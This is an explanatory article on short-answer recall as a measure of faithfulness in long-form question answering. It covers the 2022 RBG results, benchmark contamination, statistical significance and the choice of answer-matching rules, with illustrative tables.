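# Short-answer recall as a measure of faithfulness in long-form question answering, and its agreement with human judgement

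## Long answers, short gold answers and the meaning of faithfulness

In long-form question answering, a system writes an answer of a paragraph or more, usually using documents it has retrieved from a large collection such as Wikipedia. Short-answer recall is one way to score these systems. An evaluator takes factual questions from a dataset that already records a correct answer of a few words for each question (the gold short answer), has the system answer them at length, and reports the share of long answers that contain the gold short answer. That share is a useful measure of faithfulness only if the presence of the gold short answer is evidence that the rest of the long answer is faithful to the system's sources.

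Su, Li and colleagues (2022) proposed the score "as an estimation of faithfulness" in *Read before Generate! Faithful Long Form Question Answering with Machine Reading*. They wanted to show that answers from their system, RBG, contained less invented material. RBG estimates which sentences in the retrieved documents hold the evidence and steers the writing towards them. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) wrote that the score agreed with their intuition to some extent, but that "its correlation with human evaluation on faithfulness has not been verified". Dan Su and Pascale Fung, who helped devise the score, also co-wrote the survey.

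### The two sets of questions

Ordinary long-form questions give an evaluator little to match against. The main dataset of the period, ELI5, comes from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, cite "What causes traffic?" as an example of its open-ended questions, and a good answer to that question doesn't have to contain any particular phrase. Su and colleagues instead used two datasets of questions with short answers.

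The first is *Natural Questions*. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues took queries of eight words or more that several people had typed into Google, and kept those for which a Wikipedia page ranked among the top five results. An annotator read the page and marked the passage that answers the question and, where possible, the few words inside it that give a short answer. For the query "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", the gold short answer is "jet-black". Such questions are single-hop, meaning that one passage is enough to answer them. Experts who rechecked the annotators' work put the precision of the short answers at 84%. Kwiatkowski and colleagues call the marked passage the "long answer", which is different from a long-form answer written by a model.

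HotpotQA, the second dataset, is harder. For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, asked them to write questions that required both to answer, and collected 112,779 questions. One asks for the earlier band of a musician in Mother Love Bone who died shortly before the album "Apple" came out. The paragraph on Mother Love Bone identifies him as Andrew Wood, and a second paragraph names Wood as the singer of Malfunkshun, so the gold short answer is "Malfunkshun". A manual check of the development set found that 92% of questions needed more than one step. Su and colleagues took success on the dataset as a sign that a system can combine evidence from several documents.

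### Faithfulness and factual correctness

An answer is faithful to the degree that the sources given to the system support its statements, and factually correct to the degree that those statements are true. An answer can have either property without the other. If the system retrieves a page that wrongly gives Booth fair hair, an answer that repeats this is faithful but false. If the system retrieves nothing about Booth and writes "jet-black" from what the model learned in training, the answer is correct but unfaithful.

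Researchers call unfaithful content hallucination and divide it into two kinds. Ji and colleagues illustrate both with a news text reporting that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that dates the approval to 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the source. A summary that adds that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic hallucination, because nothing in the source supports or contradicts it. The terms come from Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, who defined intrinsic hallucination a little more broadly to include any statement that misuses material from the document, even if the document does not directly contradict it.

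An extrinsic hallucination can be true. Maynez and colleagues give the example of a summary that correctly dates a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article never mentions the year. They call such cases factual hallucinations. Their annotators marked the unsupported parts of one-sentence news summaries, found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries, and judged over 90% of the extrinsic ones to be wrong. So a test of correctness would have caught much of the unfaithfulness in the summarisation models of 2020. But the same study found that pretrained models, which bring more background knowledge to the task, had the highest share of extrinsic hallucinations that were true. A correct statement is therefore weaker evidence that a model used its sources when the model has more background knowledge.

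Su and colleagues move between faithfulness and factual correctness without saying so. Their analysis of short-answer recall concerns faithfulness, but their human evaluation rates "factual correctness", which they define as covering "the correctness and faithfulness of all facts" in the answer. The annotators checked statements against Wikipedia, other web pages and the gold answer, so a true statement with no basis in the retrieved passages would have lost no marks. In their conclusion, they present the new score as a way "to evaluate the factual correctness" of a system, which may then help measure faithfulness.

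Ji and colleagues begin more strictly, adopting the distinction Maynez and colleagues drew between knowledge in the source and knowledge of the world. They relax it for question answering, where they observe that most work treats world knowledge as the source, and they accept human ratings of factual correctness as measurements of hallucination. One of their examples, which also appears among Su and colleagues' outputs, is an answer that describes the Dow Jones Industrial Average as an index of 30 stock indexes. They class this as an intrinsic hallucination because Wikipedia describes the Dow as an index of 30 companies, so the answer is as much a factual error as a departure from any particular passage.

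Like these two papers, *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses "faithfulness" loosely. The word means consistency with the input where the input supplies the content, as in summarisation, and agreement with the world where the system has to supply the content itself, as in writing a news article. Long-form question answering falls between the two, since the question supplies almost none of the content and the retrieved passages supply a great deal. Anyone weighing a claim that a score tracks "faithfulness" therefore has to find out what the human judges compared the answers with.

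### Why researchers wanted a cheap score

The usual automatic score for long answers was ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words or word sequences a generated text shares with a human-written reference. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them.

Krishna and colleagues showed how easily a system can score well on ROUGE-L. On ELI5, repeating the question five times scored 20.0, more than the 16.1 of RAG, an established system that retrieves documents before it writes. Their own system scored 24.4, above the 21.2 of the longest human answers, but when volunteers compared the two, 68% of the judgements favoured the human answer and 14% the system's. They also tested whether the system relied on the passages it retrieved, which bears directly on faithfulness. When they replaced those passages with random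 paragraphs from Wikipedia, ROUGE-L fell only from 24.4 to 24.2. The system had topped a public leaderboard while making almost no use of its sources, and its ROUGE score did not show this.

ROUGE did no better when compared with human preferences. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, took pairs of answers to the same question and counted how often people preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score. Across five sets of pairs, the rate ranged from 0.43 to 0.58, where chance is 0.50. On the pairs that specialists had judged, picking the longer answer did better, at 0.68. Fan, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *LFQA-E*, also let judges declare a tie, and ROUGE matched the human verdict in 55.5% of the English comparisons and 49.7% of the Chinese ones. None of the 17 methods they tried performed comparably to human judges.

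Other studies express agreement as a correlation coefficient, the kind of evidence that Ji and colleagues found missing for short-answer recall. A coefficient runs from −1 (the score falls as the human rating rises) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). Pearson's measures how closely the paired values follow a straight line. Spearman's applies the same calculation to ranks, so only the order counts. Kendall's, in its simplest form, considers every possible pair of answers. It is the share of pairs that the score and the human rating put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

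How well a metric agrees with human judgement depends heavily on whether the comparison is between answers or systems. An answer-level correlation compares the score with the human label on each answer. A system-level correlation compares each system's average score with its average human label, which smooths out many mistakes on individual answers. For written questions in *CUS-QA* (2025), a dataset about local knowledge, ROUGE-L and similar overlap scores correlate above 0.85 with human judgements of correctness at the system level, but automatic metrics were less effective at judging individual answers.

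ROUGE-L's agreement with human ratings also depends on the kind of question. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports overall Spearman correlations between the two of 0.56 on factual questions with a closed answer, 0.11 on ambiguous factual questions, and −0.08 on open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers. ROUGE does worst on open-ended answers taken one at a time, and its higher correlation on closed questions gives some support to Su and colleagues' decision to use questions with a definite answer.

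Human judges remain the standard, but they are slow. Krishna and colleagues' annotators, mostly graduate students in computer science, needed about two minutes for each pair of answers and often did not know the subject well enough to tell whether an answer was right. Xu and colleagues hired specialists, who spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question. Their 260 judgements cost $845. Su and colleagues' human evaluation covered only 50 questions per comparison, with three annotators for each answer. HotpotQA's development set has 7,405 questions, and once a system has answered them, a program can search all the answers for a known phrase at almost no cost.

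Human judges also disagree with one another. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several annotators, corrected for chance. If P is the rate at which they agree and C the rate expected by chance, kappa is (P − C) / (1 − C), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. On the scale that Su and colleagues use, values up to 0.2 count as slight agreement, up to 0.4 fair and up to 0.6 moderate. Their annotators reached 0.47 on factual correctness when they compared RBG with FiD, its strongest rival, but only 0.06 and 0.08 in two comparisons that tested single components of RBG. Specialists disagreed too. When those recruited by Xu and colleagues chose the better answer overall, kappa ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Labels with a kappa near zero are mostly noise, so even an excellent automatic score could not correlate well with them.

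Many evaluators now use a language model as the judge. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that existing methods perform only moderately well, and that the difficulty depends on how explicit and objective the target is as well as on the length of the text. A gold short answer is about as explicit as a target can be, which helps explain why simple matching is still attractive.

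### The summarisation checks behind the score

Su and colleagues took their inspiration from summarisation. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, introduced a check called QAGS, on the principle that a question put to a summary and to its source should get similar answers if the summary is consistent with the source. Durmus, He and Diab published a close relative, FEQA, in the same year. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) sets out the three steps that the two have in common:

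1. One model reads the summary and writes questions whose answers are names and key phrases in the summary.
2. A second model answers the same questions from the source document.
3. The evaluator compares the two sets of answers, and their similarity gives the score.

For the Ebola summary, the first model might generate a question about the year the vaccine was approved. The answer is 2021 in the summary but 2019 in the source, and this mismatch reveals the intrinsic hallucination. A question about the Chinese trials has no answer in the source, which can reveal the extrinsic hallucination. The procedure takes a lot of compute because it needs two extra models. Wang and colleagues collected human judgements of consistency on summaries from two news datasets and found that QAGS correlated with them substantially better than other automatic metrics did.

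That result does not apply to short-answer recall, which measures something else. QAGS and FEQA generate questions from the text under test, so each question checks a statement in that text against the answer found in the source. In short-answer recall, the question comes from an existing dataset, and the expected answer comes from an annotator or crowd worker who read Wikipedia text that the system may never have retrieved. The evaluator checks only whether the system's text contains that answer.

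An answer to the Booth question could correctly say that his hair was jet-black but get his height, birthplace and date of death wrong. Short-answer recall would count it as a success, whereas a QAGS-type check could generate a question about each of the wrong details and find the mismatches, provided the source covers them. Another answer might describe only Booth's height and build, taking both accurately from the retrieved page. The QAGS-type check would find no errors in it, but short-answer recall would count it as a failure because it doesn't mention his hair colour.

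## How to produce the score

Su and colleagues first trained each system to write long answers, using about 500,000 question-answer pairs from a separate dataset, MS MARCO. Its questions are Bing search queries, and crowd workers wrote the answers. A model trained on the short answers in Natural Questions would probably have learned to give only short answers, such as "jet-black".

The next step is to give the systems the questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The systems that use sources first retrieve passages from a 1 August 2019 copy of Wikipedia, which has 5.9 million articles. The retriever, DPR, converts the question and each passage into a list of 768 numbers, then ranks the passages by the inner product of each passage's list with the question's. Retrieving more passages does not always help. On MS MARCO, RBG's ROUGE-L was highest with ten passages per question (24.72) and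 fell to 23.43 with fifty.

The system writes its answer from the question and the passages, up to a limit of 300 tokens (words or pieces of words). It uses beam search, which keeps the four most probable partial answers at each step and continues all of them. A program then looks for the gold short answer in each long answer and averages the results. For *m* questions, the formula is:

short-answer recall = (1/*m*) × Σ 1[*aᵢ* occurs in *Lᵢ*]

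Here *aᵢ* is the gold short answer to question *i*, *Lᵢ* is the long answer, and 1[…] is 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. Su and colleagues require only that the long answer "contain" the gold answer and do not specify the matching rule. The four made-up questions below use strict match, so the whole gold string must appear in the long answer.

| Question | Gold short answer | Part of the long answer | Match |
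|---|---|---|---|
| Which river flows through Vienna? | Danube | Vienna lies on the Danube | 1 |
| When did the Eiffel Tower open? | 1889 | It opened in 1889 and is 200 metres tall | 1 |
| Who wrote *Frankenstein*? | Mary Shelley | Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley wrote the novel | 0 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | The capital is Sydney | 0 |

The sum is 2, so the score is 2/4, or 50%. The answer about the Eiffel Tower counts as a success even though it gives the wrong height, and the correct answer about *Frankenstein* counts as a failure.

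### The results from 2022

Su and colleagues compared five systems. T5 and BART-large are pretrained language models that answer closed-book, from what they learned in training. DPR+BART retrieves three passages and places them in front of the question before BART writes the answer. FiD encodes each retrieved passage separately and draws on all of them as it writes. RBG adds to FiD a reader, which locates the evidence, and an extra round of pretraining in which the model restores missing words in a sentence using retrieved documents.

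| System | Retrieves passages | Natural Questions (%) | HotpotQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | no | 4.76 | 7.20 |
| BART-large | no | 10.44 | 9.13 |
| DPR+BART | yes | 16.37 | 11.57 |
| FiD | yes | 43.93 | 22.94 |
| RBG | yes | 43.93 | 23.36 |

The large differences separate FiD and RBG from the other three systems. RBG and FiD tie on Natural Questions, and RBG leads by 0.42 points on HotpotQA, which Su and colleagues took as support for RBG's faithfulness.

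These figures are now mainly of historical interest and are a poor basis for judging newer systems. *Retrieval as Generation* (2026) uses the same kind of score, which it calls CoverEM, and reports 45.0 on HotpotQA for its system, GRIP, nearly twice RBG's figure. On Natural Questions, GRIP scores 41.2, which is lower than RBG's score from four years earlier. This does not establish that RBG was better at simple questions, because the score depends on the length of the answers, the retriever and the treatment of gold answers. Scores can be safely compared only when the same evaluator ran the systems in the same way.

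### What was zero-shot and what was not

Su and colleagues describe their test as zero-shot, but only the generator, the part that writes the answer, had no training on Natural Questions or HotpotQA. They trained the retriever on the combined training data of KILT, a benchmark that links eleven datasets, including these two, to one copy of Wikipedia.

Results in *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the benchmark, give an idea of how much this helps. The paper measures retrieval by R-precision. If the evidence for a question lies on R pages, R-precision is the share of those pages that appear in the system's top R results. HotpotQA questions always need two pages. A version of DPR trained only on the Natural Questions and TriviaQA datasets reached 25.04% on HotpotQA, while the version trained on all of KILT reached 42.92%. On Natural Questions, which both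 versions had in their training data, the score rose only from 54.29% to 59.42%. The second version also learned from other datasets, so HotpotQA's own training questions probably explain a good part of the gain, but not necessarily all of it. Training a retriever for a single task can help further. *Improving Multitask Retrieval by Promoting Task Specialization* (2023) notes that such retrievers beat the all-KILT version on five of eight tasks.

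An evaluator who wants the retrieval to be zero-shot too can use tf-idf, which needs no training questions. It ranks pages by the words they share with the question, giving more weight to rare words. In Petroni and colleagues' tests, it scored 34.14% on HotpotQA, higher than the DPR model that was not trained on that dataset, but only 28.12% on Natural Questions.

T5 and BART retrieve nothing, so the leak did not help them. The gap between BART's 10.44 and FiD's 43.93 therefore reflects both the benefit of having sources and the benefit of a retriever trained on the same kind of question. The retriever matters less when comparing FiD with RBG, since Su and colleagues describe only one, and it should have helped both systems about equally.

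RBG had a further advantage over FiD, however. Su and colleagues trained its reader on six reading-comprehension datasets, again including Natural Questions and HotpotQA. In that training, the reader learns to mark where the short answer to a question starts and ends in a passage. When RBG writes, it chooses each word *w* from a mixture of two probabilities:

P(*w*) = *g* × P_generator(*w*) + (1 − *g*) × P_reader(*w*)

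RBG chooses each word by combining two probabilities. One comes from the language model, and the other is high for words in sentences that the reader rates as evidence. A weight *g* between 0 and 1, recalculated for every word, sets the balance between them. A reader trained to find the gold short answers in Natural Questions and HotpotQA therefore makes RBG more likely to copy words from sentences that contain them, and the score counts those answers. Even with this help, RBG only tied with FiD on Natural Questions. Its small lead on HotpotQA could come from the reader's familiarity with the dataset rather than from a general gain in faithfulness. Retraining the reader on only the other four datasets would distinguish between these explanations.

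### Is a gap of 0.42 points real?

A score from a limited number of questions has sampling error, because a different set of similar questions would give a slightly different result. The size of the error depends on the number of questions, which Su and colleagues do not state. Dan Su's doctoral thesis, *Generative Long-form Question Answering* (2022), repeats the table but does not give the number either.

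The percentages suggest which question sets were used, since each must be a whole number of successes divided by the number of questions. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020), which introduced DPR, used a Natural Questions test set of 3,610 questions, and every Natural Questions score in the table fits a whole count out of 3,610 (43.93% is 1,586 successes). Every HotpotQA score fits a whole count out of 7,405, the size of that dataset's development set. The KILT versions do not fit. *A Unified Generative Retriever for Knowledge-Intensive Language Tasks via Prompt Learning* (2023) gives their development sets as 2,837 and 5,600 questions, and no whole count out of 2,837 comes to 10.44%, nor any out of 5,600 to 22.94%. The evidence is stronger for Natural Questions, because little more than one in three two-decimal percentages would fit a whole count out of 3,610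 by chance, compared with about three in four for 7,405.

If *p* is the score as a fraction and *m* the number of questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*). For RBG on HotpotQA:

√(0.2336 × 0.7664 / 7,405) ≈ 0.0049, or about 0.5 points

The 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from roughly 22.4 to 24.3, which includes FiD's 22.94. If the two systems had answered separate samples of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 points. The gap of 0.42 is well below that, so we cannot distinguish it from chance using these totals. Natural Questions has fewer questions and a score nearer 50%, so the standard error of a single score there is about 0.8 points.

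Both systems presumably answered the same questions, so a paired comparison, which uses only the questions on which exactly one system succeeded, could be more sensitive. If there are *d* such questions, the standard error of RBG's lead is about √*d* questions. The lead is 31 questions out of 7,405, which is significant at the usual 5% level only if *d* is no more than about 250. For example, RBG might have succeeded alone on 140 questions and FiD alone on 109, in which case they would share about 1,590 of their roughly 1,700 successes each. Two systems built on the same language model could overlap that much, but Su and colleagues report only the totals, so a reader cannot check.

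Anyone who repeats the test should therefore keep the result for every question. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) uses bootstrap confidence intervals for a similar containment score. The evaluator takes the difference between two conditions on each question, resamples those differences at random many times, and uses the spread of the resulting averages as the interval. This accounts for the choice of questions but not for random variation between training runs, which can also move a score by a fraction of a point.

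### Choices when repeating the test with a current model

A current model doesn't need training on MS MARCO to write a paragraph, because an instruction is enough. The wording of that instruction can affect the score. "Answer in one paragraph" and "explain in detail" will produce answers of different lengths, and a request to begin with the answer makes the gold phrase more likely to appear. An evaluator should give every system the same prompt and publish it. The test would no longer be zero-shot if the prompt included worked examples from the training questions of Natural Questions or HotpotQA.

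Longer answers have an advantage because adding a sentence can create a match but never remove one. A model that lists five possible bands for the HotpotQA question about Mother Love Bone has five chances to include "Malfunkshun".

Huber, Aghajanyan and colleagues (2021) proposed an earlier version of the score, Answer-level Recall, in *CCQA* to test models that had no training on the expected answer format. They thought exact match, which counts an answer only if the entire output equals the gold short answer, was "overly harsh" on such models. Answer-level Recall instead requires the gold answer to appear as an unbroken run of tokens in the output, so "fundamental" does not count as a match for "fun". They capped answers at 140 tokens and set a length penalty, which adjusts how beam search weighs long answers against short ones.

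The models in that study answered closed-book and scored very low on Natural Questions. BART-large reached 1.93%, and 2.16% after further pretraining on question-answer pairs collected from the web. Su and colleagues' BART-large scored 10.44% on the same dataset with a length cap more than twice as high. It had also been trained on MS MARCO, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the higher cap.

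A stricter option is to score only the opening of the answer. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scores the text up to roughly the end of the first sentence on Natural Questions and three other datasets. This stops a model from raising its score by padding, but it measures little of a long answer. It could also penalise a good answer to a HotpotQA question if the answer identifies Andrew Wood first and names his earlier band in the second sentence. For paragraph-length answers, a fixed length cap, with the average length reported beside the score, seems the better compromise.

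The evaluator also has to decide which passages the model receives. Yang and colleagues set up HotpotQA in two ways. In the "distractor" setting, the system gets the two paragraphs the question was based on, mixed with eight others. In the "full wiki" setting, it has to find the evidence among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. If the model always receives the right passages, a failure points to how it read them or wrote the answer. If it has to retrieve them, the score also measures the retriever.

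For systems that use retrieval, it helps to record whether they retrieved the evidence. Petroni and colleagues calculated a version of whole-answer exact match that gives credit only if the system also ranks a complete set of evidence pages at the top. Under this stricter measure, RAG's score fell from 26.97% to 3.21% on HotpotQA and from 44.39% to 32.69% on Natural Questions. Most of RAG's correct answers on HotpotQA therefore came without both of the expected pages at the top, although some of the missing evidence may have been further down the ranking or on pages that the annotators had not listed.

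A source collection from the wrong date can also cause failures. For example, Su's thesis reproduces a Natural Questions test question about when the next Deadpool film is coming out, with the gold short answer "May 18, 2018". A model that uses today's Wikipedia has no good reason to give that date. Even with a copy from 2019, Petroni and colleagues discarded an average of 18% of the development and test data for most tasks because they could not match the original evidence closely enough to pages in that copy. Using a Wikipedia copy from around the time of the dataset, or removing questions whose answers have changed, avoids much of this problem.

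Current models sometimes decline to answer, and plain short-answer recall counts a refusal as a failure. The language-model judge in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* does the same, unless the reference answer itself indicates that the information is unavailable. This is reasonable when measuring helpfulness, but awkward when measuring faithfulness, because a model that finds no evidence in its passages and says so has been faithful to them. A model that refuses 20% of the questions and includes the gold short answer in half of its other answers scores 40%, the same as a model that answers everything and gets 40% right. Reporting the refusal rate and the score on answered questions distinguishes the two models.

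Some questions have several gold answers, although the formula allows for only one. Su and colleagues give the example "what are the ranks in the us navy?", which has the gold answers "E-8s senior chief petty officer" and "E-9s master chief petty officer". Petroni and colleagues treat the listed answers as equally valid, and *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* also accepts any one of them. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) instead describes a score that credits the system only if it produces every gold answer. It makes sense to accept any gold answer when they are alternative names for the same person, and to require all of them when they form a list. The navy question asks for a list, but its two gold answers leave out most of the ranks, so even an answer with both would be incomplete.

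### Test questions in the training data

Natural Questions has been public since 2019 and HotpotQA since 2018. Large language models are trained on web text, so a model may have already seen a test question with its answer. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a tool for exact search of internet-scale text, found that most contaminated benchmark entries had both the question and the correct answer word for word in the training text. Others had the question with a paraphrased answer or no answer.

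Evaluators who have a model's training data can check it for overlap with the test questions. Huber and colleagues compared eight-word sequences in the Natural Questions test questions with those in their web data and found an overlap of 1.9%, less than the 4.9% between the test questions and the dataset's own training questions. Outsiders have no access to the training data of most commercial models, so they have to test the models' behaviour instead.

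*LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) removed the passages from HotpotQA and asked nine models the questions alone. Between 26% and 41% of the answers still matched the gold answer exactly, with GPT-4o scoring highest and DeepSeek-V3 at 39%. In 2022, RBG scored 23.36% with retrieved passages and an easier criterion, under which an answer only had to contain the gold string. The two studies may not have used the same questions, but the change is large. A modern model can get a respectable short-answer recall on HotpotQA without any sources.

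Fang and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of leaked test data. But a model could also have learned from Wikipedia that Andrew Wood sang for Malfunkshun without ever seeing the question. Their other experiments help a little to distinguish these explanations. When they restored the passages and rephrased the questions without changing the meaning, GPT-4o's exact-match score fell from 69% to 57% and Qwen3-32B's from 64% to 52%, which suggests some dependence on the original wording. However, Claude 3 Haiku and Phi-4 scored three and five points higher, respectively, on the rephrased questions. When the researchers rewrote questions so that the original answer should no longer be correct, Claude 3 Haiku still gave that answer 40% of the time.

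More recent evidence comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six frontier models on 513 MMLU questions each. The test hid parts of the questions or answer options and checked whether the models could fill them in, and on average it flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorised. Most of the models were also less accurate on reworded questions. MMLU has been a standard test for years, so the rate for Natural Questions or HotpotQA may be quite different, but there is little reason to assume that either is free of memorised questions.

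A model may answer correctly without using the passages, either because it memorised the question or because it already knew the fact. Which of the two happened matters little for a measure of faithfulness. The simplest check is to run the same model on the same questions without passages and report both scores. If a model scores 60% with passages and 45% without, the passages account for far less than the full 60%.

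A more demanding check is to rewrite the key parts of the passages so that they support a different answer, which a model can give only by following the text. Fang and colleagues flagged and rewrote 71% of the HotpotQA entries in this way, and performance on that dataset fell by 30% for DeepSeek-V3 and 27% for Claude 3 Haiku. The drop may overstate memorisation somewhat, because a model could reject a rewritten passage that is absurd, such as the one that replaces "Dubai" with "Mars".

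## How to decide whether a long answer contains the gold answer

Different matching rules can give the same long answers very different scores, and Su and colleagues don't specify which rule to use. Five rules are common, and each generally accepts more answers than the one before it.

1. Raw substring. The program looks for the exact characters of the gold answer. One capital letter can prevent a match, and because the rule ignores word boundaries, it finds the gold answer "art" in the word "party".
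2. Normalised strict match. The program first puts both texts into a standard form. The usual recipe, which Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, also follow, converts capitals to lower case and deletes punctuation and articles. The program then looks for the gold answer as an unbroken run of whole words.
3. Strict match with aliases. The evaluator lists several acceptable strings for each question, and any of them counts. TriviaQA, a dataset of quiz questions, comes with such lists.
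4. Token recall. The program counts how many of the gold answer's words occur anywhere in the long answer and divides by the number of words in the gold answer. The result is a fraction, so the evaluator has to average the fractions or choose a cut-off.
5. A language model as judge. The model receives the question, the gold answer and the long answer, and decides whether the two answers agree.

Suppose the question is which gospel contains the parable of the Good Samaritan. The gold answer is "the Gospel of Luke", and the dataset lists "Luke's Gospel" as an alias. The table applies the five rules to seven made-up answers. Token recall uses whichever string gives the higher value. The last column shows the verdict a competent judge should reach.

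| Answer | Raw substring | Normalised strict match | With aliases | Token recall | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It appears in the Gospel of Luke | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | correct |
| The gospel of Luke contains it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | correct |
| Luke's Gospel contains it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | correct |
| Luke tells it in his gospel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | correct |
| It is in the third book of the New Testament | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | correct |
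| It appears in the Gospel of Matthew | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | incorrect |
| It is in Matthew, not the Gospel of Luke | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | incorrect |

Token recall gives 2/3 to both a correct answer that names Luke and a wrong one that names Matthew, because it counts "gospel" and "of" as much as "Luke". The last answer passes all four string rules even though it says the gospel is not Luke.

Whether an answer matches also depends on how the program normalises hyphens and accents. If it deletes hyphens, the gold answer to the question about Booth's hair, "jet-black", becomes "jetblack" and does not match "jet black" in a long answer. Replacing hyphens with spaces avoids this. The program also needs a rule for accents, or "Eugène" will not match "Eugene".

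### Correct answers that the rules miss

Su and colleagues print four systems' answers to two questions from their test. None of these eight answers contains a gold string, so every system scores zero on both questions. But for both questions, Su and colleagues mark the answers of BART and DPR+BART as incorrect or irrelevant and FiD's as partly correct, and they find no fault with RBG's.

The HotpotQA question asks which French ace pilot and adventurer flew L'Oiseau Blanc, a biplane that disappeared in 1927 while flying from Paris to New York. The pilot was Charles Nungesser, whose full name was Charles Eugène Jules Marie Nungesser. The gold answer is "Charles Eugène", only part of his forenames, which hardly anyone writing about him would use alone. FiD and RBG both name Charles Nungesser but get no credit. BART, which describes L'Oiseau Blanc as an aviator, and DPR+BART, which says the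 plane vanished in April 2014, get the same score.

Adding "Charles Nungesser" as an alias would fix the scoring of this question. Token recall also helps, since it gives FiD and RBG 1/2 for "Charles" and the other two systems 0. But this is partly luck, because RBG's answer also mentions Charles Lindbergh and would have scored 1/2 without naming Nungesser.

The Natural Questions example is about ranks in the US Navy, and its gold answers are "E-8s senior chief petty officer" and "E-9s master chief petty officer". Both are enlisted ranks, but the answers from FiD and RBG describe the categories of officers. Neither model's answer contains the information in the gold answers, so the recall scores of zero are defensible.

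Token recall makes this case worse. If the program deletes punctuation and takes the higher of the scores against the two gold answers, BART scores 4/5, RBG 2/5, FiD 1/5 and DPR+BART 0. BART comes first because its list happens to include "Master Chief Petty Officer", although its answer assigns the other two ranks to the Marine Corps and the Air Force.

Missed matches lower every system's score. They change a comparison only if they affect one system more than another, but a slight imbalance would be enough to erase RBG's small lead over FiD on HotpotQA.

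### How many correct answers exact match missed in 2023

Kamalloo and colleagues measured the problem by marking answers by hand. They took 301 questions from the test set of NQ-open, a version of Natural Questions that keeps only the questions and short answers, and collected 1,490 distinct answers from 12 systems. Ten systems retrieved passages and gave short answers. The other two were both InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, one prompted with no examples (zero-shot) and the other with 64 example questions and answers.

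Two of the researchers judged each answer without knowing which system wrote it, and could search the web for evidence. They disagreed on 202 answers (13.6%), and a third person settled those. The table compares the human verdicts with whole-answer exact match and three automatic judges, for five of the 12 systems. BEM is a small classifier trained on human decisions about whether two answers are equivalent.

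| System | Whole-answer exact match (%) | BEM (%) | InstructGPT as judge (%) | GPT-4 as judge (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 68.8 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 68.8 | 75.8 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.5 | 55.1 | 56.5 | 58.8 |
| FiD | 47.8 | 58.1 | 61.5 | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 64.5 | 68.4 | 68.4 | 73.1 |

Zero-shot InstructGPT scored lowest by a wide margin on exact match, but people rated it about as highly as the best retrieval systems. The Kendall correlation with the human ranking of the 12 systems was 0.23 for exact match and 0.37 for F1, a word-overlap score that also penalises extra words. The correlation was 0.70 for BEM, 0.75 with InstructGPT as judge and 0.79 with GPT-4 as judge.

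These figures come from models several generations old and apply to a stricter rule than the one short-answer recall uses. The analysis of the 493 answers that people accepted but exact match rejected is more useful today, because it indicates which failures disappear when the gold answer only has to appear somewhere in the text.

| Reason for the failure | Share of failures | Example | Does strict match repair it? |
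|---|---|---|---|
| Gold answer inside an explanation | 10.1% | "1995" and "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" | Yes |
| A few words more or fewer | 11.4% | "citizens" and "ordinary citizens" | Only if the gold answer is the shorter |
| Another name for the same thing | 9.3% | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar" | No, it needs an alias |
| Other equivalent wording | 19.5% | "a virtual reality simulator" and "a virtual reality world" | Rarely |
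| Question with many possible answers | 20.6% | The US Postal Service as an example of a government monopoly | Not if the gold list omits the answer |
| More or less precise answer | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" | Only if the gold answer is the shorter |
| Ambiguous question or wrong gold answer | 14% | "K'iche" as Mexico's largest ethnic group | No |

Strict match certainly fixes the first group. Even if it also fixed every failure caused by extra words or a difference in precision, it would fix only 36.5% of the total. That share would probably be higher if every answer were a paragraph, since most systems in this study gave short answers.

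But most of the correct answers that exact match missed from zero-shot InstructGPT must have differed from the gold answer in wording or content as well as in length. Exact match missed about 177 of these answers, while only about 50 answers from all 12 systems fell into the first group.

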